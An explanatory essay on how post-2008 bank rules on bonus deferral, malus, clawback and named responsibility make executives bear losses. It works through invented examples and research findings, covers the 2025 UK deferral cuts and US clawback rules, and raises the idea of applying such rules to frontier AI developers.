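# Making executives personally bear losses: bank rules since 2008 and their possible use for frontier AI

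## Why executives can gain from risks whose losses fall on others

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments and bank regulators rewrote the rules on how banks pay their senior staff and hold them to account. Executives had kept large bonuses earned on business that later ruined their banks. The new rules made banks hold back part of each bonus for some years and allowed them to recover bonuses already paid. In the UK, new rules also made named managers accountable for specific parts of a bank. The rules were meant to make people who take risks with a bank bear some of the loss when those risks go wrong. The same idea may apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their leaders also make decisions that could cause harm years later, mostly to other people. Whether it does depends partly on how the problem arises in banks.

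### Limited liability and convex pay

Most large banks are limited companies, so their shareholders can lose the money they put into the shares but nothing more. This limited liability lets companies raise capital from thousands of strangers. It also means that any loss larger than the shareholders' stake falls on others, such as lenders, depositors, the fund that insures the depositors, or taxpayers. Executives usually have similar protection, because the debts belong to the company, not to them.

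Limited liability matters more in banks than in most businesses because banks run largely on borrowed money. At the large US banks studied in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010), shareholders' tangible equity averaged 6.7% of tangible assets at the end of 2006. If such a bank's assets had lost about 7% of their value, its shareholders would have been wiped out and its lenders would have borne any further losses. Shares in a heavily indebted company therefore work like an option on its assets, and riskier assets can make the shares worth more.

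Lenders normally charge a bank more when it takes more risk, but they charge less if they expect the government to rescue it. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that this unwritten guarantee gave large banks cheap credit and a reason to take excessive risks. The cash cost of the UK bank rescues peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country.

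Pay can add to this asymmetry. Salary does not depend on results, while variable pay (bonuses and share awards) does. But a bonus cannot normally fall below zero, so the executive's personal loss stops at a fixed point, usually zero pay, however much others lose. A payoff that rises with good outcomes but does not fall equally with bad ones is called convex, and it encourages risk-taking.

A bonus that rises with profit but cannot fall below zero can reward an executive for taking risks that earn the bank nothing on average. Suppose an executive's bonus is 1% of their division's profit, with no bonus in a loss-making year. If the division breaks even, the executive gets no bonus. If it instead has an equal chance of making or losing £100m, its average profit is still zero, but the executive's average bonus is £0.5m.

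Losses that appear late make this problem worse. A loss in the same year as the gamble at least costs the executive that year's bonus, but a long-term loan or a complex security can produce fees now and fail years later, after the bank has paid the bonus.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a risk-neutral executive, who cares only about the average outcome, must choose between two projects. There is no discounting, so £1 in year 4 is worth the same as £1 today.

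Suppose a bank executive must choose between two projects. The safe one earns £50m for certain. The risky one books a profit of £100m in year 1 but then has a 10% chance of losing £1,100m in year 4, so on average it loses £10m (£100m minus a tenth of £1,100m). The bank pays the executive a bonus of 1% of booked profit in year 1. The executive therefore gets £1m from the risky project and £0.5m from the safe one, and chooses the project that loses money on average.

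The bonus does not depend on what happens in year 4. If the possible loss were twice as large, the risky project would lose £120m on average and the executive would still get £1m. Under fully symmetric pay, the executive would also bear 1% of the original loss, which means a 10% chance of owing £11m. The risky project would then be worth minus £0.1m to the executive on average, so the executive would choose the safe one. Few people with £1m bonuses could pay £11m, so full symmetry is hard to achieve in practice.

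Shareholders may not object to the risky project either. Suppose the bank keeps the £100m year-1 profit and has a further £300m of shareholders' money to absorb losses. The £1,100m loss would use up that £400m and leave lenders and taxpayers to bear the other £700m. The table gives each party's gain or loss in £m, ignoring the cost of the bonus to the bank.

| Outcome | Total | Shareholders | Lenders and taxpayers | Executive's bonus |
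|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, no loss (90%) | +100 | +100 | 0 | +1 |
| Risky project, loss in year 4 (10%) | −1,000 | −300 | −700 | +1 |
| Risky project, average | −10 | +60 | −70 | +1 |
| Safe project | +50 | +50 | 0 | +0.5 |

Shareholders also prefer the risky project, because it earns them an average of £60m, compared with £50m from the safe one. An executive who owned shares and received no bonus would make the same choice. The damage comes from tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. Here such a loss would exceed the shareholders' money, and other people would bear most of it.

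### The dispute over 2008

Economists disagree about whether pay of this kind helped cause the crisis. Some argue that pay plans led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders, a view Bhagat and Bolton (2011) named the Managerial Incentives Hypothesis. Sceptics reply that the executives themselves lost fortunes.

Commentators who blamed executives' decisions on bad judgement, not pay, most often cited two New York investment banks. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan at a fire-sale price in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. The chairman of Bear Stearns got $61m for shares that had been worth $963m at their peak a year earlier, and Lehman's chief executive had a paper loss of $931m. Several commentators inferred from these losses that the two men could not have seen the danger.

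Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, used company filings to work out what the top five executives at each firm had taken out before the collapse. They counted from 2000 to 2008 and left salaries aside. Their figures, in millions of January 2009 dollars, are these:

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
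| Value of stock left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total taken out | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout the period lost most of their money, while the executives made large net gains. Neither firm's pay arrangements required them to return past bonuses. Both firms' executive teams had also sold more shares by the end of 2007 than they still held in 2008, although the Bear Stearns chairman had kept about twice as many as he sold.

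Both firms already made executives wait five years before selling share awards. The wait did little to restrain executives who had held top jobs for many years, because they could sell another batch each year. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise once the share price passed set levels, which it usually did within about a year.

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the pay gave executives a reason to accept a higher chance of ruin later in return for better results now, so nobody can rule it out as a cause of the decisions. They do not claim to have shown that it was one. Executives who kept so many shares evidently did not expect a collapse, and an executive who did not see the risk would have acted the same way under any pay plan.

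That seems right, but executives who had a net gain over the nine years still lost a lot of money in the collapse. Unlike the executive in the invented example, the Bear Stearns chairman had a great deal to lose. He held more than $1 billion of the bank's stock and options at the end of 2006, and his cash bonus for that year was about $18m.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 banks. The median chief executive held stock and options worth about eight times a year's pay. From the end of 2006 to the end of 2008, chief executives lost an average of $31.5m on shares, with a median loss of $5.1m, and lost more on options. More than three-quarters reported no share sales. A search found no contracts that would have protected chief executives against a falling share price.

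The two economists mainly tested whether banks did better in the crisis when the chief executive's wealth moved more closely with the share price. They calculated how many dollars each chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's shares at the end of 2006, then compared that figure with the bank's results during the crisis. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in the dollar measure was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity about 10.5 points lower. Large cash bonuses relative to salary were also associated with poor returns, but not after the regressions controlled for the bank's size and book-to-market ratio. The economists found no harmful effect from options either. They interpret these results as evidence that chief executives took risks they mistakenly believed would be good for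 shareholders.

These are correlations, and chief executives with large stakes may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. More importantly here, the test concerns executives' alignment with *shareholders*. In the invented example, executives and shareholders both prefer the project that harms everyone else, and banks like that would produce much the same pattern when the losses came. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite earlier research suggesting that a closer link between pay and share prices could add to the risk of wider financial instability. Their findings are good evidence against the claim that chief executives knowingly cheated their shareholders, but much weaker evidence against the claim that banks took risks at the expense of lenders and taxpayers. The findings also suggest that giving executives more shares is a poor way to prevent that kind of risk-taking.

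### From pay principles to personal responsibility

Regulators acted before economists had settled whether pay contributed to the financial crisis. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities and international bodies, issued nine principles on pay. Its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) described pay as one of many causes of the crisis. The evidence for this was mostly opinion, including surveys in which over 80% of market participants thought pay had encouraged the build-up of risk.

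The Forum's account of how bonuses worked is more useful than the surveys. Bonuses had risen in good years much more than they fell in bad ones. Even when a whole firm lost money, most staff still received a large part of what they had earned in the boom. The Forum argued that these bonuses encouraged risk-taking even though they resembled salaries. Firms cut the bonuses of people whose results lagged behind those of competitors, and taking more tail risk was a way to lift short-run results. Staff therefore had a reason to take that risk and little to fear from a loss that hit the whole firm.

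Two of the principles directly address this problem. Pay should be symmetric with risk outcomes, so that bonuses shrink or disappear after poor performance, and the timing of payment should match the time over which risks play out. Under a third principle, firms should adjust pay in advance for risks that have not yet produced losses. The Forum compared a trader who closes all positions by the end of each day to a colleague who earns the same profit from long-term loans that may fail years later. Many banks would have paid them about the same.

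The Forum thought that banks needed both to adjust pay for risk in advance and to make it depend on later results. Advance adjustments rely on measures of risk, which have gaps that staff can exploit. Results can also come too late, because very large losses are infrequent and an employee who expects to leave soon may be gone before one occurs. The Forum suggested that banks place some or all of a bonus in the equivalent of an escrow account, cancel it if the firm or the employee's own positions did badly, and not pay it early to people who left. It called this "clawback", although cancelling money before the employee receives it is now usually called malus.

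The Financial Stability Board (2009), the Forum's successor, issued standards in September for putting the principles into practice. The standards covered areas such as board oversight and the link between a bank's total bonus pool and its need for capital. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed both documents, but national regulators still had to turn them into rules.

Changing how executives are paid does not settle who was responsible for a failure. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, examined this question after a scandal over the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Senior bankers mostly told the Commission that they had not known what was happening. Those who could not claim ignorance said that everyone had taken part in the decision, so no individual was to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient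 Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the crime together. Under the system the UK then used to approve individual bankers, banks had not in practice given anyone meaningful responsibilities, and regulators rarely acted against people at the top.

The Commission believed some of the ignorance was deliberate. It said executives knew that regulators would not punish them for what they could not see, and they "promptly donned the blindfolds". This was a judgement about motives by politicians who had heard the witnesses, and nobody measured how common the behaviour was. But executives do have a reason to stay ignorant if a penalty depends on what they knew. A pay cut triggered automatically by a loss avoids this problem, though it can take only the pay it covers. The Commission wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person,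 who would keep it even after delegating the work or deciding jointly with others. It also called for some bonuses to be held back for up to ten years.

Five tools come out of these proposals and the rules that followed:

- Deferral means paying a bonus in stages over later years instead of at once.
- Malus means cancelling or cutting a deferred award before the executive receives it.
- Clawback means recovering pay that the executive has already received.
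- Named responsibility means recording in writing which senior manager answers for which area, as UK banks have had to do since March 2016 under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime.
- Personal liability means that executives themselves can face fines, damages, a ban from the industry or prosecution.

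## Holding bonuses back until losses can appear

A bank that pays a bonus in stages can cancel the unpaid part, a step known as malus, if losses later appear in the business behind it. Before the financial crisis, no UK rule required this. According to *Bonus regulation*, a Bank of England guide to the rules (Angeli and Gitay, 2015), banks could pay a whole bonus in cash at the end of the year, and the major ones held back executive directors' awards for only one to three years. UK rules on deferral and malus took effect in 2010, and EU-wide requirements followed in 2011.

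### From award to payment

The rules cover material risk takers, the employees whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's risk. Each year the bank first sets their bonuses, and it is supposed to allow for risk at this point, before anything has gone wrong. Before and during the crisis, the major UK banks based executive directors' long-term awards entirely on measures of return that ignored risk. By 2014 such measures determined about 30% of the average award.

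The bank then pays part of the bonus at once and defers the rest. Under the 2011 rules, large banks had to defer at least 40%, or 60% for senior executives and for anyone with a bonus of £500,000 or more. They also had to pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments instead of cash.

Angeli and Gitay give the example of a £500,000 bonus with three years' deferral. The employee receives £200,000 at the end of the year and £100,000 on each of the next three anniversaries. An instalment "vests" when the employee becomes entitled to it. The rules did not allow the deferred pay to vest faster than it would in equal instalments.

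Until an instalment vests, the bank can reduce or cancel it. The bank must have the power to do so when a past risk turns into a loss, when misconduct by the employee comes to light, when risk management has failed, or when the bank's own results worsen materially. Suppose the bank discovers a serious failure in year 2 and uses malus to cancel everything still unpaid. The employee loses £200,000 but keeps the £300,000 already paid, which is 60% of the bonus.

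The bank usually decides whether to apply malus, rather than following an automatic formula. Regulators have tried to make that decision visible. Before the 2014/15 pay round, the UK's conduct regulator, the FCA, told the chairs of banks' pay committees that it was good practice to show each award before and after the cut and explain the difference to staff. Regulators also expect a bank to freeze payments to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut. But they let the bank decide how serious an incident must be to trigger a pay review.

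Banks do use the power. Bankers in the UK lost £290 million to malus in 2014, according to a post by Tanaka and Thanassoulis on the Bank of England's staff blog. Its use had grown since 2010 as failures in risk management came to light. The total is weak evidence of whether malus deters bankers, because it leaves out cases where a bank could have cut pay and chose not to.

Paying bonuses in shares adds some exposure to losses without requiring a decision by the bank, because the award loses value if the share price falls. But it aligns the executive's interests with those of shareholders, who may gain from excessive risk. A debt-like award would put the executive in a position closer to that of the bank's lenders, because its value could fall but never rise above a maximum fixed at the start. Angeli and Gitay reported that banks made very little use of such awards. Banks found them costly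 to set up, shareholders disliked the interest payments, and recipients disliked losing the chance of a gain.

### How much a lost bonus deters

In the previous section's invented example, the safe project earns £50m and pays the executive £0.5m. The risky one books £100m, pays £1m, and has a 10% chance of losing £1,100m in year 4.

Now suppose the bank defers the entire bonus until after year 4 and cancels it if the loss occurs. The executive has a 90% chance of receiving £1m, so the risky project is worth £0.9m to them on average. That is more than £0.5m, so the executive still chooses it.

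If the chance of loss is *p*, the risky project is worth (1 − *p*) × £1m to the executive, which is less than £0.5m only when *p* is greater than 50%. At a 50% chance of loss, the executive would be indifferent, even though the project would lose the bank and its creditors £450m on average. Under malus, an executive whose gamble fails forfeits the £1m bonus but pays nothing more. The size of the loss therefore still makes no difference to the executive, whether the bank loses £1,100m or ten times as much.

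A bank can do better by also cancelling bonuses from other years. Choosing the risky project gains the executive £0.5m if nothing goes wrong. A 10% chance of forfeiture outweighs that gain only if the executive could lose more than £5m, made up of the £1m from this project and over £4m of other unpaid bonuses. Deferral therefore deters more when unpaid bonuses build up over many years, and the amount that builds up depends largely on the length of the deferral period.

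### The UK rules before and after October 2025

The 2011 rules set a minimum deferral period of three to five years, and most large UK banks chose three. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought this too short. From 2016, regulators required banks to defer bonuses for seven years for senior managers, with no deferred payment before year three, and for at least five years for staff in risk-managing roles.

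The argument for seven years was based on how long problems take to emerge. The mis-selling of payment protection insurance took many years to emerge, and fines for rigging Libor came several years after the conduct. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had also compared executives' long-term awards, which lasted three to five years on average, with a typical business cycle of five and a half years and a credit cycle of eight to 30 years.

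In October 2025 regulators reversed much of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), a policy statement issued jointly with the FCA, set a four-year minimum deferral period for all material risk takers subject to deferral. The previous seven-year minimum had applied only to higher-paid senior managers, those with total pay above £500,000 or variable pay above 33% of the total. News reports and the regulators' own announcement described a cut from eight years to four. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) explains that the eighth year came from a further wait of six to 12 months before executives could sell deferred shares. Regulators abolished that wait too.

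The share that banks must defer also fell. They previously had to defer 60% of a large bonus, but must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. The table applies the minimum rules to a £1m bonus for a higher-paid senior manager, assuming equal instalments.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral period | 7 years | 4 years |
| First deferred instalment | Year 3 | Year 1 |
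| Wait before selling deferred shares once vested | 6 to 12 months | None |
| Amount paid or awarded upfront | £400,000 | £532,000 |
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Each deferred instalment | £120,000 | £117,000 |
| Still unpaid just before the year-4 instalment | £480,000 | £117,000 |

The earlier start to payments matters almost as much as the shorter period. If the loss in the running example appears just before the year-4 instalment, the bank could cancel £117,000 of the bonus under the new rules, compared with £480,000 under the old ones. With a 10% chance of loss, the average cost to the executive falls from £48,000 to £11,700, both far below the £0.5m gained by choosing the risky project.

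The difference is also large for an executive who has had a £1m bonus every year for a long time. Just after each new award, the executive would have £3m of unpaid bonuses under the old minimum and £1.17m under the new one. If the bank cancelled all of the unpaid bonuses after a loss, the old rules would deter the risky project once the chance of loss exceeded about 17%, while the new rules would do so only above about 43%.

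The regulators gave two sorts of reason for the change, one of which concerned safety. The Prudential Regulation Authority said an internal analysis showed that banks had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. It had first proposed deferring senior managers' bonuses for five years, then shortened the period further after hearing from firms. It argued that banks could deal with later discoveries by freezing pay during investigations and cutting awards from other years.

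The other reason was that regulators thought the change would help UK banks compete for staff, because most other countries with such rules require shorter deferral. They also hoped banks would move some pay from salaries back into bonuses, which a bank can cut when things go wrong.

The 70% figure supports deferring pay for four years rather than three, but it gives weaker support for choosing four years over seven. It implies that 30% of bad outcomes came to light after four years, and that more than a fifth surfaced in the fourth year, when only the last quarter of the deferred money would remain. The figure also counts outcomes without weighting them by size, so it may be a poor guide to the rare, very large losses that matter most here. Freezing pay helps only if an investigation has begun before the money vests.

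Banks may hold bonuses back for longer than the four-year minimum. But regulators also let them apply the new terms to unvested bonuses from earlier years, so executives could receive some of those sooner than the original terms allowed. One change made the rules stricter by requiring banks, after a bad outcome, to consider cutting the pay of accountable managers in more senior positions as well as that of the people directly involved.

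### Why a longer delay can backfire

People usually prefer money now to the same sum later, so a bank that defers a bonus may have to offer a larger one. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) found some evidence of this at six major UK banks. Shareholders therefore have a reason to keep deferral periods short even when they want managers to be careful.

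*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) models what happens when a regulator overrides that choice. A manager can make later failures less likely by putting effort into managing risk, but the bank's owners can observe only whether failures appear. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp, 2014), an earlier paper by the same economists, describes the trade-off in delaying a bonus. Its example is an employee who brings in business and also has to check it, and the failures are loan defaults and customer cancellations. Waiting gives the owners better evidence of how careful the employee was, but it costs more because the employee is impatient. The owners delay the bonus until further evidence is no longer worth the cost of further delay.

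As an invented example, suppose careful work costs a manager the equivalent of £100,000 in effort and lowers the chance of a failure by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that 70% of failures come to light within three years and 90% within seven. The manager values money 10% less for each year of waiting, while the owners do not mind when they pay.

If the manager loses the bonus whenever a failure appears within three years, careful work raises the chance of collecting it by 14 percentage points. Each £1 paid in three years is worth about 73p to the manager today, so the bonus must be about £980,000 to make the effort worthwhile. With a seven-year wait, careful work raises the chance of collecting by 18 percentage points, but each £1 is worth only about 48p today, so the bonus must be about £1.16m. The longer wait gives the owners more evidence, but they pay more for the same care.

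Without a rule, these owners would choose three years over seven. Society might want more care than they do, because owners do not bear all the losses from a bank failure. But owners can respond to a seven-year rule by redesigning the contract and accepting less care. In slides from 2019, Hoffmann and colleagues treated such rules as an indirect tax on pay contracts, because owners may pay for less careful management if the rule makes it more expensive.

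Whether they do depends partly on what the manager could earn elsewhere. In the model, a moderate deferral requirement reliably increases care only if the manager's best alternative is good enough. The bank must offer such a manager a valuable package however much care it wants, and once it has to pay late, it can make the delayed money depend on later results at little extra cost. When the manager's alternatives are poor, the effect depends on how information about failures arrives over time. A long enough requirement always backfires, because encouraging care becomes so expensive that the owners accept more risk.

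Hoffmann and colleagues also ask when deferral rules should supplement capital requirements, which make owners bear more of a bank's losses. This framing is useful because owners with more to lose would have less reason to look for ways around the rule. Their model does not show whether four or seven years is too long for actual banks. That depends on how impatient bankers are and how quickly losses surface, and the regulators' internal analysis offers only initial evidence on the second.

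### A simulation with no benefit from deferral

Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2016), in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking*, were more pessimistic for a different reason. They treated each annual bonus as a call option on the bank's earnings, which pays out in good years and costs the banker nothing in bad ones. They then examined the effect of calculating bonuses over several years at a time.

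Calculating bonuses over a longer period lets losses offset profits. If a division makes £100m one year and loses £100m the next, a bonus of 1% of annual profit would pay £1m, but a bonus of 1% of two-year profit would pay nothing. The longer period reduces what a banker gains from volatile earnings, but the bonus still cannot fall below zero. A banker who cares only about average pay would therefore always prefer more volatility if changing the bank's risk cost nothing.

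Changing a bank's level of risk has drawbacks for its chief executive, such as extra effort, conflict with the bank's culture and the chance of dismissal if a riskier strategy fails. The economists estimated the size of these drawbacks using data on 85 US banks from 2004 to 2006, almost the same sample as Fahlenbrach and Stulz used. They assumed that each chief executive was content with the bank's level of risk at the end of 2006. In their calculations, they then replaced the one-year bonus period with periods of two and five years. Neither change reduced risk-taking, even when they assumed that the bankers disliked risk.

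Much of this result follows from the assumptions. If taking risk still raises average pay slightly and reducing it is costly, a banker who cares only about average pay will not reduce it. A banker who dislikes risk might, and Jokivuolle and colleagues say that deferral works for such a banker if the costs of change are low enough, but they estimate that those costs are high at most banks. The simulation starts from the risk that banks already had, so it is a better test of whether deferral would make bankers reduce existing risks than of whether it would discourage them from adding new ones.

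The simulation has no separate malus decision, but this makes no difference in the running example. A five-year bonus period would combine the £100m profit with the £1,100m loss and leave the executive with nothing, as full deferral and malus would. More importantly, unlike the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, the simulation takes the pay contract as given, so it leaves out any attempt by shareholders to restore the old incentives. Tanaka and Thanassoulis think shareholders would try to do so. They doubt that deferral helps much at banks the government is expected to rescue, because it preserves the link between the chief executive's choice and what shareholders want.

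### What happened at actual banks

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on the UK rules. It examines the 2010 Remuneration Code, which required banks to defer more of executives' bonuses and attach performance conditions to them. The sample covered 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies between 2006 and 2012, according to *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?*, an account of the research by its host university, Chicago Booth. The method resembles difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group.

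After 2010, UK banks and other UK companies both became more exposed to system-wide financial stress and contributed more to it, but the increase was smaller at the banks. The Code may have slowed the rise in risk at banks, as regulators would have hoped, but risk there still rose. Bank chief executives were also more likely than those at other UK firms to leave without being forced out.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of deferral because the Code changed several features of pay together, and UK banks were also building up capital under tougher requirements that other companies did not face. Some of the difference may therefore have nothing to do with bonuses. In the 2016 version of the research, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, banks deferred more pay after the Code, but the deferred bonuses became less sensitive to performance, although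 the Code was meant to make them more sensitive. If risk did fall relative to other firms, it may not have fallen for the reason regulators intended.

Kolasinski and Yang (2018), in *Managerial myopia and the mortgage meltdown*, tested whether executives who had to wait longer for their money before 2008 ran safer firms. They measured how soon chief executives' contracts allowed them to sell stock or exercise options, and in what amounts. Firms whose chief executives could cash out more, sooner, had greater exposure to subprime mortgages, a higher probability of financial distress, and lower risk-adjusted share returns during the crisis.

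This result is compatible with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that banks did worse when their chief executives had larger stakes, because Kolasinski and Yang measured how soon executives could cash in their stakes. An executive can have a large holding and still be free to sell much of it before a loss appears, as the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were. Jokivuolle and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Gopalan and others in which chief executives with shorter-term pay were more likely to invest short-sightedly. At the 109 US banks in that study, chief executives' pay had an average duration of little more than a year.

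These findings are the best evidence in this group of studies that timing matters, but nobody assigned the contracts at random. A board that wanted rapid growth in subprime lending might also have offered pay that executives could cash quickly, so a compulsory delay might not have changed the lending. The restrictions also differed from malus. They limited when executives could sell shares and options, which exposed executives to the share price for longer, whereas malus lets the bank take the award away altogether.

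### Malus in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can assign bonus schemes directly, which avoids the problem of boards choosing them. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) describes such an experiment at the Bank of England. Participants chose how much risk to take and how much effort to put into finding projects. Some received a bonus proportional to their investment returns, with no penalty for negative returns. Others faced a bonus cap or malus.

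The proportional bonus encouraged risk-taking, and both restrictions reduced it. Their effect was significantly weaker when participants had to reach a performance target to receive any bonus, whether the target was fixed or depended on how others did. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) reported in a summary of the work, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, that the effect disappeared in some cases.

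Suppose the bank in the running example pays no bonus on profits below £80m. The safe project then earns the executive nothing. The risky project is still worth £0.9m to the executive on average, even with full deferral and malus, and would be worth something unless a loss were certain. The threat of losing the bonus cannot deter the executive from the risky project, because the safe one would not have paid a bonus anyway.

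A follow-up study by Harris, Tanaka and Soane with 253 participants tested bonuses that depended on outperforming peers. People took more risk under these schemes, and malus and the cap restrained them much less. This fits the Financial Stability Forum's view that comparisons with competitors encouraged risk-taking before 2008. Participants took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

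The experiments are good evidence that malus can change choices when the rest of the pay scheme does not work against it. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a bank. The follow-up used university students, according to a news report by Jones, and no laboratory session can reproduce a four-year or seven-year wait. An experimenter can also apply malus every time the rules require it, while a bank's pay committee has to decide whether to cut a colleague's bonus.

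## Taking back pay already received

A bank can cancel a bonus only while it still holds the money. After that it needs clawback, the right to make an executive repay. UK banks depend on clawback more than they used to, because in October 2025 regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years but left the minimum clawback period for higher-paid staff at seven. In the earlier example of a senior manager's £1m bonus, the manager has received £883,000 just before the year-4 instalment, up from £520,000 under the old rules. From year 4 to year 7 the bank has nothing left to cancel and can only try to recover what it has paid. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counted clawback among the safeguards that made shorter deferral acceptable, so the case for shorter deferral depends partly on whether clawback works.

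### From trigger to repayment

Under the PRA Rulebook, a bank must try to recover a bonus if there is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a material error. It must also try if the bank, or the employee's business unit, suffers a material failure of risk management. A sharp fall in profits is enough for malus but not for clawback. An executive whose gamble goes wrong without any error, misbehaviour or failure of risk management can therefore lose unpaid bonuses but keep those already paid.

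The clawback period runs for at least seven years from the date of the award. For senior managers, the bank can extend it to ten years if the bank or a regulator has opened an investigation that might lead to recovery. The PRA proposed this extension in *Clawback* (2014), and it applies to bonuses for performance years starting in 2016 or later, according to the law firm blog CMS Law-Now (2015). Because the period starts at the award, an instalment paid four years later stays recoverable for only three more years unless the bank extends the period. For material risk takers who earn no more than £660,000 and receive no more than a third of it as variable pay, the minimum period is five years for deferred bonuses and one year for other bonuses. Small banks are not required to have clawback.

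The bank decides whether to take back pay, usually through the board committee that sets pay. The PRA expects each bank to have a written procedure that sets out who reports an incident, who decides, and how the employee can respond. The committee should consider the people who caused the failure, those who ought to have known about it and did too little, and senior staff who were accountable because of their position.

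The bank must seek "an appropriate amount", which may be some or all of the bonus, but no formula sets it. The PRA lists considerations such as fines, direct losses, harm to customers and damage to the bank's reputation, and the committee also weighs how close the employee was to the failure. This discretion lets a committee treat a distant supervisor more leniently than the person who hid a loss. It also means that two banks could demand very different amounts for the same failure, and that an executive cannot predict with much confidence how much they would have to repay.

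Collecting the money is harder still. A bank applies malus by withholding pay, but to apply clawback it has to persuade the executive to repay, deduct the sum from other pay, or sue. The executive may have spent the money or left the bank. UK rules partly address this by allowing a bank to award a bonus only if it will be able to recover an equivalent amount, and its right to do so continues after the employee leaves. But the rules require the bank only to make "all reasonable efforts", so it can comply and still recover nothing.

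Tax also makes it harder to take back pay. Suppose an executive pays 47% tax on a £1m bonus and keeps £530,000. If the bank demands the full £1m, the executive has to find £470,000 from other savings unless the tax authority refunds the tax. If the bank asks only for the £530,000, it is left £470,000 short unless it can recover the tax itself.

### The American rule for listed companies

US law has a narrower trigger for clawbacks and is stricter about fault. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make stock exchanges mandate clawback policies for listed companies. The SEC (2022) adopted the resulting Rule 10D-1 twelve years later. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq had until 1 December 2023 to adopt a policy, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

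The rule applies when a company issues an accounting restatement, which corrects accounts it has already published. It covers both large corrections, known as "Big R" restatements, and smaller "little r" ones. WorldatWork's *SEC Adopts Executive Compensation Clawback Rules* describes a little r restatement as one that fixes an error too small to matter in the old accounts but that would cause a material misstatement if left uncorrected.

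The company then works out what its executive officers would have earned on the correct figures and recovers the difference. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) calls this "no-fault" recovery, because even an executive who had nothing to do with the mistake must repay. Under the text of the rule reproduced by PwC, the company may not reimburse the executive for the loss.

| | UK banks | US listed companies |
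|---|---|---|
| Who can lose pay | Material risk takers, including leavers | Current and former executive officers |
| Trigger | Misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management | An accounting restatement |
| Must the executive be at fault? | Responsibility affects whether and how much the bank recovers | No |
| Period covered | Seven years from award for higher-paid staff, extendable to ten for senior managers | The three financial years before the company determined that it had to restate |
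| Amount | An "appropriate" amount, decided by the bank | All pay above what the correct accounts would have produced |
| Protection against the loss | Staff must promise not to hedge or insure against it | The company may not indemnify the executive |

The American rule avoids some of the weaknesses of the British one. A board has much less room to spare a colleague, and an executive gains nothing by staying ignorant. But the rule only reverses an overpayment. Suppose a company reports a profit of £100m, pays an executive 1% of it, and later finds that the true figure was £60m. The executive repays £400,000 and keeps £600,000, the amount they would have received if the accounts had been right. Other laws punish fraud, but under this rule someone who inflated the figures on purpose would lose only the excess, and would keep even that if nobody found the error within three years.

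The rule also does not cover losses from tail risks, which matter most here. If the risky project in the running example fails, the bank records the £1,100m loss in year 4. That loss is a new event, and the year-1 accounts were correct on the information available at the time. The bank therefore has nothing to restate, and the executive keeps the bonus. A restatement trigger covers less of a company's risk when the company reports more of that risk honestly.

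Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. The stock exchanges' clawback standards, which apply when a company restates its accounts, had not yet taken effect. Even if they had, they probably would not have led anyone to recover the executives' bonuses, because the bank had already disclosed the unrealised losses in the notes to its accounts.

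### The unfinished rule for US banks

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act also requires six federal agencies to prohibit incentive pay that could encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with assets of $1 billion or more. The agencies proposed a rule in 2016 but did not finalize it. In May 2024 three of them proposed the same text again, and a fourth followed in July. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, explained at the time that Section 956 requires all six agencies to act jointly, but the SEC and the Federal Reserve did not join.

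The proposal combined deferral, forfeiture and clawback. A bank could have recovered pay from a senior executive or significant risk-taker for at least seven years after it vested if that person's misconduct had caused the bank significant financial or reputational harm. This period would have been longer than the British one because it ran from vesting. But the trigger was narrower, because it required misconduct or certain other wrongdoing by the individual. The executive in the running example, who took a bad gamble openly, would probably have escaped this rule too.

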